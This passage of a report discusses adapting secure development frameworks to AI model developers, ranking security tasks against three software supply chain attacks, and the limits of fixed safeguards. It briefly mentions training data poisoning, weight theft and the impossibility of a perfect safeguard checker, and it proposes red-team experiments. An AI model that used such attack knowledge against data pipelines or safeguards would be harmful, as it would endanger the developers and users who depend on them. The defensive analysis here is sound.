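The rule can mislead when lists pass along a supply chain, because "unknown" means only that whoever wrote the list does not know. The base model's producer presumably knows much of what it trained on and has decided not to publish it. If Alder Valley marks the data as unknown, the entry is true, but the other hospital could think that nobody knows. Alder Valley could prevent this by naming who probably has the information, or by linking to the producer's own list if there is one.

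A developer that publishes a shortened organisational profile could make the same distinction by marking tasks as "not done" or "not disclosed", so that customers don't assume an undisclosed task was skipped.

A signed list can still be wrong, and CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate questions, outside the scope of the minimum elements. Customers can use analysis tools to look for unlisted components in an ordinary program, but finding an unlisted dataset by examining a model is much harder.

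Component lists bring their clearest security benefit after someone discovers a flaw. A customer with a good list can search it for the faulty component within minutes. CISA says organisations with such lists respond much faster than those without them, but it gives no figures. The same could work for a poisoned dataset if the developer listed the exact version it used.

### Testing frameworks against three real attacks

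To find out which security tasks matter most, Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, compared frameworks with three major attacks on ordinary software. The attackers used different ways in:

- **SolarWinds.** The intruders altered the company's updates in its build system, before SolarWinds signed them.
- **Log4j.** A volunteer accidentally added a flaw to a popular logging library in 2013. Attackers exploited it widely after its disclosure in 2021.
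- **XZ Utils.** Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to a compression tool from 2021, gained the maintainer's trust, and added a backdoor in 2024.

Hamer and colleagues selected 106 of 262 reports about the attacks. They identified what the attackers did and matched each action to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 203 attack techniques. The attackers used 114 of these techniques, including 94 in SolarWinds, but only 12 appeared in all three attacks.

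The team then linked the techniques to 73 security tasks from ten frameworks, including the SSDF, SLSA and the federal attestation form. It used four methods: chaining together existing mappings, querying a language model, using ATT&CK's own list of mitigations, and collecting actions and recommendations from the reports. In a test of 150 pairs, the language model's answers matched those of the human researchers 82% of the time. To limit such errors, the team kept a link only if at least three of the four methods produced it, which left 235 of 4,366 candidates. For tasks that no framework contained, only three methods were available, and at least two had to produce the link.

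Each task received a score:

score = number of attacks it helps against × number of techniques it helps against

Multi-factor authentication, for example, helped against two attacks and two techniques, so it scored 4. Role-based access control scored highest, at 90, followed by system monitoring at 87 and boundary protection, such as firewalls, at 75. The fourth task, monitoring changes to configuration settings, scored only 33.

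Hamer and colleagues also calculated two percentages for each framework. Completeness is the percentage of all helpful tasks that the framework includes, and coverage is the percentage of the framework's tasks that helped.

| Framework | Completeness for SolarWinds, Log4j, XZ Utils | Coverage for SolarWinds, Log4j, XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161, on supply chain risk | 68%, 71%, 69% | 57%, 55%, 45% |
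| SSDF | 51%, 53%, 59% | 51%, 49%, 46% |
| Federal attestation form | 43%, 47%, 48% | 55%, 55%, 48% |
| SLSA | 8%, 9%, 7% | 50%, 50%, 33% |

SLSA's low completeness is unsurprising, since it deals mainly with the integrity of builds. Comparing the SSDF with the attestation form is more informative because CISA made the form by selecting tasks from the SSDF. This compares a full framework with a tailored one, though only on paper. Of the 37 tasks that helped against SolarWinds, the SSDF includes about 19 and the form about 16. A slightly larger share of the form's tasks helped, but CISA dropped about three helpful tasks when it shortened the list.

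Three helpful tasks were missing from all ten frameworks, so a company could follow every framework and still have gaps: supporting the open-source projects it depends on, scanning each environment for anomalies, and arranging partnerships to respond to attacks. The team also found that the task on updating components did not cover releasing updates in stages. Some Linux distributions, such as Debian, did release updates in stages, which reduced the number of systems that received the XZ Utils backdoor.

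Hamer and colleagues recommend adding their five top-ranked tasks to the SSDF because it includes none of them. Their mapping probably understates the SSDF's coverage, because it counts a task only if the framework has one with an equivalent meaning, and the SSDF spreads access control and protected environments over PS.1 and PO.5. NIST's AI profile matches the ranking more closely, with explicit advice on least privilege and a new task on continuous monitoring (PO.5.3), but the study did not evaluate that profile.

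### How far the ranking can guide a developer

A link between a task and an attack technique doesn't mean the task would have stopped the attack. The study credits role-based access control with helping against the XZ Utils attack, but the attacker, Jia Tan, had become a maintainer and so had a maintainer's access. Access control might have limited what a maintainer could do alone, but it could not have kept Jia Tan out. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, found the backdoor after noticing its effect on performance, before anyone is known to have exploited it.

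The ranking also depends on written accounts of three attacks. Investigators described the SolarWinds intrusion in much more detail than the other two, with 316 attacker actions compared with 45 for Log4j and 168 for XZ Utils. A task that counters many of those actions scores high even if another task alone would have ended the attack earlier. Training and management support score low because they don't counter a specific technique. Hamer and colleagues leave the question of how effective the tasks are to future research.

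An AI developer could reuse the method behind the ranking but shouldn't adopt the ranking itself, because none of the three attackers poisoned training data or stole model weights. Corvane could replace ATT&CK with ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, and count, for each of its 48 tasks, how many of the techniques used in known incidents the task would counter. The counts would at least give people who disagree about a priority something specific to discuss. But there are far fewer well-documented attacks on model development than on ordinary software, so one new incident could change the order.

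### Evidence of adoption

Researchers have measured adoption in ordinary software on a much larger scale. Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022), in *OpenSSF Scorecard*, studied an automated tool that scores open-source projects on 18 security measures. They matched 13 of them to SSDF practices and collected scores for 832,422 JavaScript packages on npm and 191,483 Python packages on PyPI. Only about 3% of the packages on each site had a published security policy.

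They also found a flaw that still applies to automated assessment. A check for dangerous patterns in a project's automated workflows gave an empty project full marks because it had no workflows. An AI developer could similarly get a clean result from running a source code scanner on a folder that contained only model weights.

A single company offers more detail about how people make choices. Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026), in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*, worked with a large European manufacturer that wanted to align itself with NIS2, an EU directive on the cybersecurity of essential and important organisations. Their method has five stages:

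1. Study the directive and index its provisions.
2. Work out how the company fits within its scope.
3. List the provisions that could lead to technical or organisational measures.
4. Choose focus areas with the company's IT staff and managers, considering its resources, the maturity of work already under way, and the directive's aims.
5. Produce documents for the chosen areas, including one on secure software development.

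This is tailoring, although it starts from a law instead of the SSDF and the company doesn't make AI models. The fourth stage is useful for AI developers too, because a company that already monitors its networks well may gain more from working on its weakest area. But choosing by resources and existing work could also favour projects that are easy to finish. Galvão and colleagues state that they do not verify compliance. Because they studied one company with no comparison group, they also can't show whether the company's choices reduced incidents.

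Earlier work with 30 industry and government organisations, cited by Hamer and colleagues, identified industry-wide participation as one of the five main challenges in securing software supply chains. That work was about software in general, and none of these studies surveyed AI developers about which SSDF tasks they adapt or omit.

### NIST's proof and the limits of fixed safeguards

A mathematical proof gives organisations a different reason to tailor their frameworks, or at least to keep revising the tailored versions. The proof, which NIST (2026) announced on 9 June 2026, supports moving to a "continuous-monitor-and-update" model of security for AI. NIST describes it as extending to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel, the mathematician known for his incompleteness theorems.

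Gödel's first theorem concerns systems of axioms, the basic statements from which mathematicians prove others. It applies if the axioms never lead to a contradiction, can express ordinary arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer program. Any such system leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. Adding one of these statements as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the larger system has unprovable truths of its own.

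The parallel with security is that a developer can add a rule for every attack it discovers and still have a set of rules with gaps. A related argument from computer science, which is a textbook result and not NIST's proof, shows how such reasoning can apply to a safeguard:

1. Suppose a checker can examine any program and always predict correctly whether it will delete a certain file.
2. Someone writes a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the prediction.
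3. If the checker predicts that the program will delete the file, the program leaves it alone. If the checker predicts that the file is safe, the program deletes it.
4. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

The argument depends on the demanding assumption that the checker answers for every program and is always right. A real safeguard can avoid the contradiction by blocking anything it can't clear, though it will then refuse some harmless requests. Results of this kind therefore rule out a perfect checker but not a very good one. They also don't show how many gaps a particular safeguard has or how long an attacker would need to find one.

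The lesson for an organisational profile is to give decisions review triggers and expiry dates, as Alder Valley did with its decision to omit adversarial samples. This also fits PO.6, the practice on continuous improvement in the draft of SSDF version 1.2. But a general limit on fixed safeguards can't show which baseline is best, because it would apply to all of them. For example, a developer should prefer a filter that fails once in a million attacks to one that fails once in ten, even though both are incomplete.

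Such a limit doesn't guarantee that an update will help, either, since fine-tuning can disturb behaviour that was fine before.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies above compares tailored and untailored programmes under controlled conditions, so they don't show whether tailoring the SSDF to AI models reduces incidents. A company may have made such a comparison privately, and other researchers may have published one.

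Part of the difficulty is that serious incidents are rare. Suppose that 10% of companies with an untailored programme have one each year, and that tailoring halves the rate to 5%. With 20 companies in each group, a researcher would expect two incidents in one group and one in the other, which could easily be chance. The approximate number of companies needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is:

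n = 7.84 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

Such a study would need about 860 companies for a year. Far fewer companies train the most capable models, and they would be unlikely to let a researcher choose their security programme at random.

A simple comparison of companies that tailor secure development frameworks with those that don't would be misleading. Companies that tailor carefully probably also have larger security teams, which could explain any difference. Companies with better monitoring also find incidents that others miss, so a better-protected company may report more of them. Anthropic, for example, found the three incidents it reported in July 2026 only after it searched its own records.

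Smaller experiments are more realistic. A developer with 40 similar fine-tuning projects could plant harmless, marked documents in each dataset, then randomly assign half the teams the standard checks under PW.3.1 and the other half checks tailored to their data. It could count how many planted documents each group found and how many good documents it wrongly rejected. A red team could also try to copy a file of fake weights from two differently protected clusters. Either experiment would directly compare two versions of the same task, but neither would show how often real attackers succeed, since they may use methods the testers didn't think of.
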